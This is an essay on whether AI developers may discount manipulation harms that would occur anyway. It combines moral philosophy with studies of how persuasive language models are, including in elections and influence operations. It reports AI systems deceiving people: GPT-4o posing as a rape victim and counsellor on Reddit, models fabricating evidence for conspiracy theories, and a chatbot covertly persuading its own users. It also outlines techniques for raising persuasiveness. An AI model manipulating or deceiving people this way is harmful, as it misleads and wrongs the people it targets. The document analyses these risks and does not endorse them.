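# Whether AI developers may discount harm that would happen anyway: releasing persuasive models into an already large supply of online manipulation

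## The argument that one more persuasive model changes nothing

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can change people's opinions and behaviour through conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that these models now out-persuade champion debaters and professional fundraisers in text. The skill is useful to a charity looking for donors and equally useful to a government running an influence operation (an organised and usually covert campaign to shape public opinion or debate).

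A company that builds a persuasive model has to decide whether the harm some users will do with it is a reason to restrict or withhold it. One possible answer is that it isn't, because the harm will happen with or without this model. The internet is already full of deceptive content, rival companies sell similar models, and anyone can download others for free. Whether this argument works depends partly on how online influence operates and partly on moral philosophy, where people have debated the same reasoning for decades, often with weapons as the example.

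### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do through reasons, information or appeals, as when a doctor lays out the evidence for a vaccine. Manipulation means influencing people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement, as when someone acting for a foreign government poses online as a local mother and invents a vaccine injury.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts by whether they define it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. It notes that nagging and guilt trips are hard to reconcile with defining manipulation as hidden influence, since the target can hardly miss them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) treats manipulation as a harmful subset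 of persuasion that deliberately undermines the target's capacity to reason. It also distinguishes process harm, which comes from the manipulation itself whether or not the target changes her mind, from outcome harm, which arises only if the attempt succeeds and leaves her worse off.

If people have stopped listening, further attempts at manipulation may do little outcome harm, but each deceptive conversation still wrongs the person it targets.

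### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the developer's argument has five lines:

1. Manipulation online is already abundant.
2. Other developers offer models of similar persuasive power, and will go on offering them whatever this developer does.
3. So releasing this model adds almost no harm to what would happen anyway.
4. Harm that would happen anyway does not count against an action.
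5. So the harm that people do with persuasive models does not count against this release.

People who make this argument usually leave the fourth line unstated, but without it nothing follows about what the developer may do. They also treat "almost no harm" in the third line as if it meant "does not count" in the fifth. A small harm is still a small reason not to release the model, and it might be decisive for a developer with little to gain from the release.

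Part of this argument appears in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. The framework holds that a model which merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal "marginal risk", the policy term for the risk a model itself adds. It does not conclude that developers may therefore discount the harm, and it warns that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases into a substantial one, even when each release looks acceptable by itself.

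This argument long predates chatbots. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed it in a 1975 essay, translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). He describes a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the job if he turns it down. Glover's first worry is how much this would excuse, since someone can always be found to work as a hired killer or police torturer. But he thinks the argument is very hard to answer for anyone who, like him, judges decisions by their consequences.

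Glover replies that even if someone else would do the weapons research, accepting the job may still have worse consequences overall than refusing it, because refusing has side effects. The scientist who refuses can look for useful research that his replacement might never have done, and a refusal on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues. Glover concedes that such effects will sometimes be too weak to matter, as may be true for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects. A refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell, however, could matter a great deal, and a leading AI company is presumably closer to Russell's position. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for an ethics course, explains that Glover accepts that an act is not wrong if it truly makes no difference.

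Politicians have used the same defence for arms exports. In 2014 the Hong Kong police fired British-made tear gas at pro-democracy protesters, and the foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, replied that "They could buy CS gas from the US." Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument. He points out that it can be factually wrong, because an additional seller may push prices down and allow the regime to buy more weapons than it otherwise could. Another persuasive model could likewise lower the price of a persuasive conversation.

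### One developer and its rivals

Suppose a developer has finished a model somewhat more persuasive than its roughly ten rivals. Some rivals are proprietary, so users can reach them only through the owner's servers. Others are open-weight, so anyone can download the parameters that determine how the model behaves, and nobody can recall them afterwards. The developer can withhold its model, release it as it is, or release it with safeguards against covert campaigns, such as identity checks on heavy users and monitoring for networks of fake accounts.

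The developer in this case would run the model on its own servers, and the safeguards depend on that. Once a model's weights are public, as Tse and colleagues explain, the developer can no longer see who uses the model or for what, and users can train away the built-in refusals.

The scenario is close to reality. Hackenburg and colleagues tested models from four companies and found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive. Advanced open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). If the developer withholds its model, covert campaigns will probably have an equally good one before long, but an election may take place before they do.

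Marginal harm is the difference between the harm if this developer releases and the harm if it does not. Total harm is the harm that all contributors cause together. Each of eleven developers might truthfully say that its own release adds almost nothing, even though the manipulation their models make possible together is severe. Julia Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, finds the same pattern in driving and in buying coffee. Climate change would be just as bad with one fewer driver, and it is hard to believe that one fair-trade cup makes any grower better off. If every driver and shopper may reason this way, nobody does wrong by contributing to some of the largest harms that people cause.

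Marginal harm also depends on what an unrestricted release is compared with. The developer could instead withhold the model or release it with safeguards, and the argument counts against both. If a campaign that cannot use this model simply moves to a rival's, then withholding the model prevents nothing, and neither does blocking the campaign's accounts. A developer that uses the argument against withholding should therefore explain why it has safeguards at all. And if every company dropped its safeguards on the assumption that the others' models were available anyway, the assumption would become true because they had all acted on it.

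### Five situations behind "it would happen anyway"

The phrase "it would happen anyway" can describe at least five situations, which call for different evidence and may deserve different moral verdicts.

| Situation | Everyday example | With persuasive models |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement by another agent | A driver refuses to dump rubbish in a wood, and the firm sends another driver. | A campaign shut out of one model uses a rival's. |
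| Overdetermination | Two campers each empty a bucket over a fire that one bucket would have put out. | Several campaigns on different models spread the same rumour, and any one of them would have been enough. |
| A threshold already passed | A supporter votes for a candidate with an unbeatable lead. | Fake accounts have already driven the genuine members out of a forum, and more arrive. |
| A flattened response curve | A twentieth leaflet drops into a letterbox whose owner stopped reading at the fifth. | New messages compete for attention that people have already spent. |
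| An addition too small to notice | A household runs a heater in a power shortage and lengthens the blackout by a hundredth of a second. | Each of a million readers ends up very slightly worse informed. |

In replacement, someone else would cause the harm only if the first agent refused, like the other rubbish driver, whereas in overdetermination others are already causing it, like the two campers who are both pouring. A developer that claims it would be replaced is therefore predicting what others would do, and it has to show who would step in, how soon, and with how good a model. If its model is more persuasive than its rivals' models, then to that extent the rivals cannot replace it. The more strongly the developer tells customers that its model is better, the harder it is to convince critics that the model makes no difference.

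Some harms add to those caused by others instead of replacing them. A regime that buys its rifles from one state will not buy the same rifles from another, so the harm of one sale replaces the harm of the other. But several states can *offer* to sell at the same time, and Christensen argues in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* that each offer further insults the regime's victims. He calls the harm of the offers additive and the harm of the sale substitutive. A developer that courted political consultants known for running fake accounts would be open to the same complaint, whatever its competitors did.

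The voter and the household with the heater come from Glover, who uses them to distinguish two cases in which one person's act seems to make no difference. An election has a sharp threshold. A candidate whose rival has 1,000 votes loses with 999 and wins with 1,001, and a vote that does not decide the result has no effect on it. In a blackout, harm increases gradually, because every heater prolongs it by an amount too small to perceive and these amounts add up. Glover would hold each household responsible for its fraction of the noticeable harm, so on his view only the voter can claim to have changed nothing.

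Harm may also level off as the supply of manipulation grows, so that each addition does less harm than the one before. An addition may still do some harm, and how much depends on how far the harm has levelled off. That can't be determined from the quantity of manipulation in circulation alone.

Glover also warns against an illusion of scale, in which a benefit or harm seems trivial because the whole problem is so large. A donation that saves one person from a famine barely reduces the death toll, but it matters no less to that person. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so a model's share of all online manipulation could be too small to show up in any statistic and still include thousands of people who were cheated.

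### Which premises are empirical and which are moral

Three of the argument's claims are empirical: manipulation is already abundant, similar models are available, and the release adds almost no harm. The third does not follow from the first two alone. It also requires that extra supply now has little further effect, or that rivals would supply nearly everything the developer held back. The fourth line, which sets aside harm that would happen anyway, is the only moral premise, and no measurement of persuasion could establish or refute it.

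Nefsky's classification of replies to such arguments fits this division. One can argue that the act does or might make a difference, or grant that it makes none but deny that there is therefore no reason to refrain. She thinks the second reply is harder to defend than it looks, because anyone who appeals to fairness, or to membership of a group that does harm, must still explain why these considerations should govern an act that plays no part in causing the harm.

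A case from the philosopher Victor Tadros, which Christensen discusses, makes the moral premise hard to accept as a general rule, though. A soldier who is about to kill a villager offers a traveller, Jim, some jellybeans to do the killing instead. The villager will die either way, and the jellybeans would otherwise go to waste, but Tadros thinks it is surely wrong for Jim to accept. If Tadros is right, the general rule is false, because harm that would happen anyway sometimes counts. However, Christensen sees a difference between Jim and many arms exporters. Jim intends the death, while an exporter may merely foresee that the buyer will misuse the weapons, and would be just as content if rebels destroyed them on delivery. The developer resembles the exporter because it earns its fees whether or not anyone uses the model to deceive. Tadros's case therefore leaves open whether the developer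 may discount harm that would happen anyway.

Someone who accepts the moral premise still has to say whether the permissibility of an act depends on the facts or on the evidence available. Christensen imagines a seller whose evidence strongly suggests that no one else is offering the same weapons at the same price. The seller goes ahead, but others were in fact offering them. The sale did no damage, but it was wrong given the seller's evidence. He also imagines an official who approves a harmless sale without looking at the evidence, which happened to be favourable. Developers are at some risk of doing the same, because most evaluations of open-weight models, according to Tse and colleagues, still do not systematically compare them with the tools that people already have. A company that has not made this comparison can only guess that its release adds almost nothing, though it may be right.

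Christensen also distinguishes an exporter who sells only if the sale is unlikely to make a difference from one who would sell regardless. A developer is like the second exporter if it would have released its model even if the model had turned out to be far more persuasive than anything else available. In that case, the existence of ten rivals was not its reason for releasing the model.

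## How persuasive current models are

The second part of the developer's argument is that other companies offer models of similar persuasive power. Researchers can test this by having people talk to different models and measuring how much each model changes their views. If a campaign could use a rival's model instead, a new release adds only the persuasive power it has beyond the best alternative, which may be a small part of the new model's total effect.

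### Models against debaters and canvassers

The best evidence on the total effect comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting data. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or a model that argued for it, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic. The persuasive effect is how many points more favourable participants ended up than the control group.

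The models beat every group of human persuaders, even though the best performer in each group except the random laypeople won £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues for everyone and each spent about eight paid hours on research.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect (points) | The models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | The 87 best performers from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
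| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semifinalists or better at major international competitions, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the models' average. Among participants who started out opposed to a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

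For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back and trained for eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI and look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After training, they made more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The models' effect was still 4.1 points larger than theirs.

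In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that gifts of less than a pound may be weak evidence of how people decide on real donations.

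### Why the models win

A debater typically took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The researchers think the models are more persuasive because they can fit more factual claims into a conversation. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and a restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%, so the inaccurate claims seem to have helped too. Participants were bad at spotting inaccurate claims. Whether they felt lied to had almost no correlation with the share of their partner's claims that were false.

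It isn't clear why more claims would persuade better. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a given person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The slowdown changed speed, length and number of claims at once, so it can't by itself show that the number of claims affected persuasion.

Claims also seem to matter less for what people do than for what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask British adults to sign real petitions on issues such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. The conversations raised signing rates by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The strategies and models that changed attitudes most were no better than the others at getting signatures. Of the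 eight strategies in the second experiment, the information-heavy one was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause, so a campaign mobilising its own supporters may gain little from a model that is unusually good at winning over opponents.

### Voters, and how long the effect lasts

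Opinions about candidates are harder to move than opinions about policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans discussed the 2024 presidential election with a model that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the favoured candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100. The effect was larger among opponents. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the average effect of a political advertisement according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). The shift was more than 10 points on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, which most people had presumably thought about less. Participants in these studies knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), a warning that a covert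 campaign would not give.

About a third of the effect on voters remained after a month, but much less survives over a longer period. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 participants, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months. A campaign that wants to change a society's opinions permanently would have to keep talking to people, but one that contacts voters in the last week before an election would lose little of the effect.

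Laboratory results can overstate or understate how persuasive models are. They may be too high because the researchers paid people to sit through these conversations, which most people could ignore outside a study. Linch infers from the modest visible impact so far that AI is still somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in a broad sense, which includes building relationships and capturing attention. But results may also be too low, because researchers follow ethical rules that a manipulator would ignore. Linch recounts how a team from Zurich secretly let GPT-4o argue on a Reddit debating forum, where it posed as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. It seems to have changed minds at a rate that put it in the 98th percentile of users, while OpenAI's test, in which contractors rated written arguments, had placed the model around the 78th.

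### How far models differ from one another

Chen, Kalla and Le's *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) is the benchmark that best shows the differences between companies. In August 2025 they assigned 12,988 Americans to one of two issues: whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the reduced college fees that states offer their residents, and whether the federal minimum wage should rise to $15. Models from four companies argued for the reduced fees and against the higher wage. In November 2025 another 6,157 people talked to newer models, which always argued against the participant's own view. The table shows the increase in the percentage of people who took the model's side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, so its figures aren't comparable with the points on a 0 to 100 scale above.

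| Company | Model, August 2025 | College fees | Minimum wage | Model, November 2025 | Both issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 | Gemini 3 | 14.7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 | GPT-5 | 15.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 | Grok 4 | 11.8 |

A human campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for the reduced fees by 13.5 percentage points, less than any of the models did. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because they had a whole conversation to answer objections.

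Claude came first in every column, and Hackenburg and colleagues later found a newer Claude model in first place too, so its lead is probably real, though not large. On the minimum wage in November, Claude led Grok by 6 percentage points, which is probably too much to be chance, but its 2.2-point lead over GPT-5 could be.

The ranking also depends on the prompt, the instructions the user gives the model. Chen and colleagues told half of the chatbots simply to persuade and the other half to rely on information. The information prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. These figures are imprecise, but they suggest that a campaign manager who tried both prompts could have found GPT-5 about as persuasive as Claude Sonnet 4.5, the "most persuasive" model.

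Chen and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that persuasion depends on facts. They had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations. The use of sources and numbers had practically no relation to how far people moved, while urging people to do something, such as call a representative, was associated with larger shifts. This makes it less certain that models persuade by making more factual claims, but it doesn't refute that explanation, because the ratings measure how prominent evidence was rather than how many claims a model made, and the strategies were not assigned at random.

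*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between three older model families, GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3, but it included only a few studies of each.

### What makes a model more persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models with 76,977 British participants across 707 political issues to compare four possible sources of persuasive power.

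Ten times as much computation in a model's initial training was associated with a modest increase in persuasion, about 1.6 points on a 0 to 100 scale. But among models that companies had refined with their own methods, there was no reliable relation between the amount of computation and persuasion.

Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text, can affect persuasiveness more than scale does. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, are thought to be the same size, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. That is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. The share of the newer version's claims that were accurate was also about 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI may not have intended either change, so a developer could release a noticeably more persuasive model without having tried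 to make it so.

The researchers also tried post-training aimed at persuasion. They trained a second model to predict how a reply would change someone's opinion, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This added 2.3 points to open-weight Llama models but only about 0.6 to proprietary ones, perhaps because a proprietary model's drafts resemble each other, so choosing among them makes less difference.

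The easiest way to make a model more persuasive is to change its prompt, which any user can do. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence, rather than only to be as persuasive as possible, raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. The same instruction lowered the share of the newer GPT-4o's claims that were accurate to 62%, from 78% with other prompts. The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a Llama model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

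Personalisation, or adapting the argument to what is known about the listener, added only 0.4 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants, however, GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had 81% higher odds of persuading than a human without such information, as reported in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). Because the persuader and the information both differed, this comparison doesn't show how much the personal information contributed.

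Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in the 2025 study that a model combining the most persuasive settings would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. They also estimated that almost 30% of the model's claims would be false.

### Whether open-weight models keep up

The persuasion training had its most worrying result on the smallest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which can run on a laptop. Its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model. It was still less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already released by then.

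Copying the method takes some work, because the model that chose the replies was trained on 56,283 conversations, each with a record of how much it changed a real person's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues keep most transcripts of their 2026 experiments private, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models. A state-run influence operation could presumably pay for its own experiments, but a small group of activists might struggle to.

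There is less evidence on recent open-weight models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested ten new models, several of them open-weight, and found that the latest reasoning models were considerably better at persuasion than their predecessors. But the models had to persuade other language models, and it isn't obvious that people react the same way. Open-weight models are only months behind the best proprietary ones in general ability, but general ability doesn't determine how persuasive a model is, as the two versions of GPT-4o show.

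Fine-tuning can also change how readily an open-weight model tries to persuade. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on harmless persuasive text. Without any instruction to persuade, the model then attempted persuasion on conspiracy topics in 59% of tests, up from 23%. These figures count attempts, whether or not they would succeed.

### Informing people and correcting false beliefs

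The persuasive ability that helps manipulators also helps people who want to correct falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100 when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance. GPT-4o with its normal safeguards promoted the theories just as readily and almost as effectively.

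Truth had an advantage in some other respects. Participants who heard the case for a conspiracy theory and then got a correction ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Arguments against a theory also influenced what people said they would post on social media far more than arguments for it did. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it became about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but remained almost as effective at refuting them. Some of the remaining effect came from true statements selected or arranged misleadingly, which fact-checkers would find hard to flag.

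Models can also correct more ordinary misconceptions. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. The conversations weakened the misconceptions. Warning participants that the model was biased against their party reduced this effect by 28%, so most of it remained even when people had a reason to distrust the model.

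A developer can point to real benefits of a persuasive model, including better-informed voters and more money for charities. But if rivals would cause nearly the same harm anyway, they would probably provide nearly the same benefits too, so a developer that disclaims all responsibility for the harm on that basis can't take full credit for the benefits.

### Whether a new model is a duplicate

In persuasive skill alone, most new models roughly duplicate what is already available. In the November 2025 benchmark, a campaign that lost access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and switched to GPT-5 would have kept about 83% of the effect, and perhaps all of it with a better prompt. A company whose model performed like Grok would have added nothing to what a campaign could already get from the other three models. For petitions, Hackenburg and colleagues found broadly similar effects across models, so a new model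 would be even less likely to stand out.

The claim is weaker for a company whose model leads. An update like the one to GPT-4o can add 3.5 points, which matters if a close vote takes place before others catch up. If that lead faded at the same rate as the models' total effect, only about half a point would remain after ten months. The developer imagined earlier, whose model is somewhat more persuasive than its ten rivals, would add a similar advantage, modest and probably temporary, to a large effect that is available elsewhere.

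However, two equally persuasive models may not be equally useful to a liar, because one may refuse more often. Costello and colleagues told four leading models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied in 88% to 97% of conversations and raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 complied in 21%, mostly argued against the theories, and lowered belief by 14 points. If a developer's own model complies, counting GPT-5.2 among the alternatives overstates how easily a liar could replace it.

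A developer that wants to claim its model only duplicates what is already available would have to test how well it persuades people compared with the best alternatives. The tests would need to use the most effective prompt for each model and include instructions to deceive as well as to inform. Published experiments can't replace these tests because they cover models that companies had already released, and post-training can make the next model more persuasive even if it is no larger.

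## How far online manipulation is limited by attention rather than supply

The developer's first premise, that online manipulation is plentiful, is true. The harm may be saturated, meaning that further supply adds little to it. Or most of the manipulation may never have done much damage, because hardly anyone reads or believes it.

### From production to action

Suppose a covert campaign wants people in a certain town to stay at home on election day. It has to produce a message, such as a false report of violence at polling stations, and get it onto residents' screens. The residents then have to notice the message, believe it, and stay at home. The campaign can fail at any of these steps.

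AI has made manipulative posts much cheaper to produce. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) models a propagandist's expenses and concludes that even a rather unreliable language model can save money. By 2025, a propagandist no longer needed an AI company's servers. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had small models play political characters on ordinary consumer hardware, with no human writing or checking the posts.

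The later steps have not become cheaper to the same degree. Felix Simon, who studies AI and society at Oxford, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that a persuaded voter costs a campaign $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods. The model makes the conversation itself almost free but cuts the total cost by only a quarter to a half, because the campaign still has to pay to reach people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, an earlier version of their study of debaters and canvassers, likewise caution that exposure varies more than persuasiveness and can matter more.

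However, sending more messages can still reach more people even if most messages go unread. If 2% of recipients read a message, and that share stays the same, ten times as many messages will find ten times as many readers. This is why spammers can make a living from tiny response rates. But if recipients have a fixed amount of attention, say half an hour of scrolling a day, ten times as many messages compete for the same half hour. Only this second kind of limit produces saturation, and we can't tell from a low response rate which kind applies.

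Even when attention is fixed, extra manipulation can do harm, depending on what it displaces. Readers may be no worse off if a new lie replaces an old one, but they are probably worse off if it replaces a news report.

The Pentagon's covert campaigns suggest that distribution is harder to get than content. In 2022 researchers described a pro-Western network of well over 100 accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed for breaking their rules on manipulation. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) reports that later campaigns have bought advertising, which reaches millions of people. A persuasive model would not have lowered the price of those ads.

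People may also distrust a model. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments, with 3,208 Americans in total, in which a short warning reduced a model's persuasive effect by about 46%. But people also trust models that don't deserve it. When Costello and colleagues had models argue for or against conspiracy theories, participants who heard the case for a theory found the model more informative than those who heard the case against it, and came away trusting AI more.

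Some evidence on where real falsehoods fail comes from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, reviewed 112 of its fact checks of content that AI had, or may have, produced or altered. They judged that 66 of the items had little or no potential to cause specific harm:

| Why the item had little potential for harm | Items |
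|---|---|
| Too few people believed it | 24 |
| The topic was inconsequential | 19 |
| It was only narrowly inaccurate | 17 |
| Those who believed it lacked the means or the motive to act on it | 6 |

People in Britain had seen the 112 items tens of millions of times, so attention was not the only obstacle. The other 46 items had substantial potential for harm, for example through scams, bad health advice or incitement to violence. The researchers judged the items' potential for harm but did not measure what happened. Fact-checkers pick claims that seem worth checking, so the proportion may be quite different among all online falsehoods.

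### Eight weeks with a secretly persuasive chatbot

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) that most research on AI persuasion studies people who have no choice about being exposed to it. Kalla's field experiment from November 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, comes closer to ordinary life. It randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first group got a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups got an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation afterward in which a model openly tried to persuade them.

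Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 1,000 members, and with groups that size a shift of 0.034 is hard to distinguish from zero.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This seems right for most users and most political topics. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may go weeks without mentioning economic policy, so a chatbot that discusses the topic only when the user raises it will have few chances to persuade them.

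The result also bears on saturation, but it doesn't help the developer's case. If years of online manipulation had already moved people as far as they could go, the open conversation should have failed too. Instead it worked about as well as such conversations do in other studies, so these people's views on the policy could still change a good deal. The stealth chatbot probably failed because people weren't giving the subject sustained attention.

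The experiment provides only limited evidence about influence operations. A small total effect could mean that the chatbot rarely got to argue, or that it argued often but badly. If it rarely got to argue, a stealth chatbot might do much better on a subject that people bring up all the time, such as their health. The experiment also imitates a chatbot that works against its own users, whereas most covert campaigns use a model to write posts or run fake accounts. A shift of one percentage point, if it is real, would be a million people in a population of 100 million, but only a very widely used chatbot could reach a population that large.

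### The 2026 midterm elections

American campaigns tried persuasive AI on voters in 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, published days before the November midterms, describes chatbots that campaigns load with approved material and use to text voters. One chatbot can hold thousands of conversations a day. It records what voters care about and sometimes tries to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in heavily Republican West Virginia, used the chatbots despite being "personally pretty against AI."

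*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites figures from one campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters responded, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, out of every million voters targeted, 17,000 would reply and 1,700 to 3,400 would talk for at least an hour. If one in ten of these long conversations changed a vote, the campaign would gain 170 to 340 votes, which would matter only in an extremely close race.

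Still, these figures measure attention, not persuasion. The 1.7% reply rate is hard to judge without knowing how many voters reply to texts from human volunteers. It could be low, normal or good by comparison. Even a low rate would not show that the campaign had run out of people to reach, because texting twice as many similar voters might have produced twice as many replies.

Tadepalli also infers from the election results that AI persuasion doesn't appear to be what moved voters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending. If the advertisements had changed minds, he argues, there should have been a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

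This is weak evidence. Polls go wrong for many reasons, such as who agrees to answer them and whom the pollsters expect to vote, and a four-point error could easily hide a smaller effect in the other direction. The effect would probably be smaller, since the average political advertisement moves people by only about one point out of 100, judging by the comparison with Lin and colleagues' chatbots. The last polls would already include the effect of any earlier persuasion, so that persuasion would leave no gap between the polls and the result. The Republicans might also have lost by more without the advertisements.

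AI makes a video advertisement cheaper to produce, but the viewer still can't argue with it, and the large effects found in laboratories come from conversations. The $187 million is therefore better evidence about cheap production than about persuasive models. The midterms offer some evidence about the effect of cheaper production, because the main buyers of these advertisements gained no visible advantage.

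The results make a huge effect unlikely, since AI that shifted the vote by ten points would have been hard to miss. They can't rule out an effect of a point or less. A campaign could find out much more by sending AI texts to a random half of its list and surveying both halves afterwards.

### Influence operations with much output and few readers

Governments and their contractors now use AI routinely for covert propaganda. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) opens with cases from a threat report that Anthropic published in September 2026. Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to mass-produce articles. DiResta thinks AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of such campaigns, but that it is still doubtful whether they influence public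 opinion.

The measured reach of these campaigns is small. *Cheap Tricks*, a review by Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, found that operators had AI write their content and invent fake people. The output was plentiful but low in quality and, judging by engagement, rarely reached real audiences. OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT covered five campaigns, and according to Tadepalli, none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign has spread. Several operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

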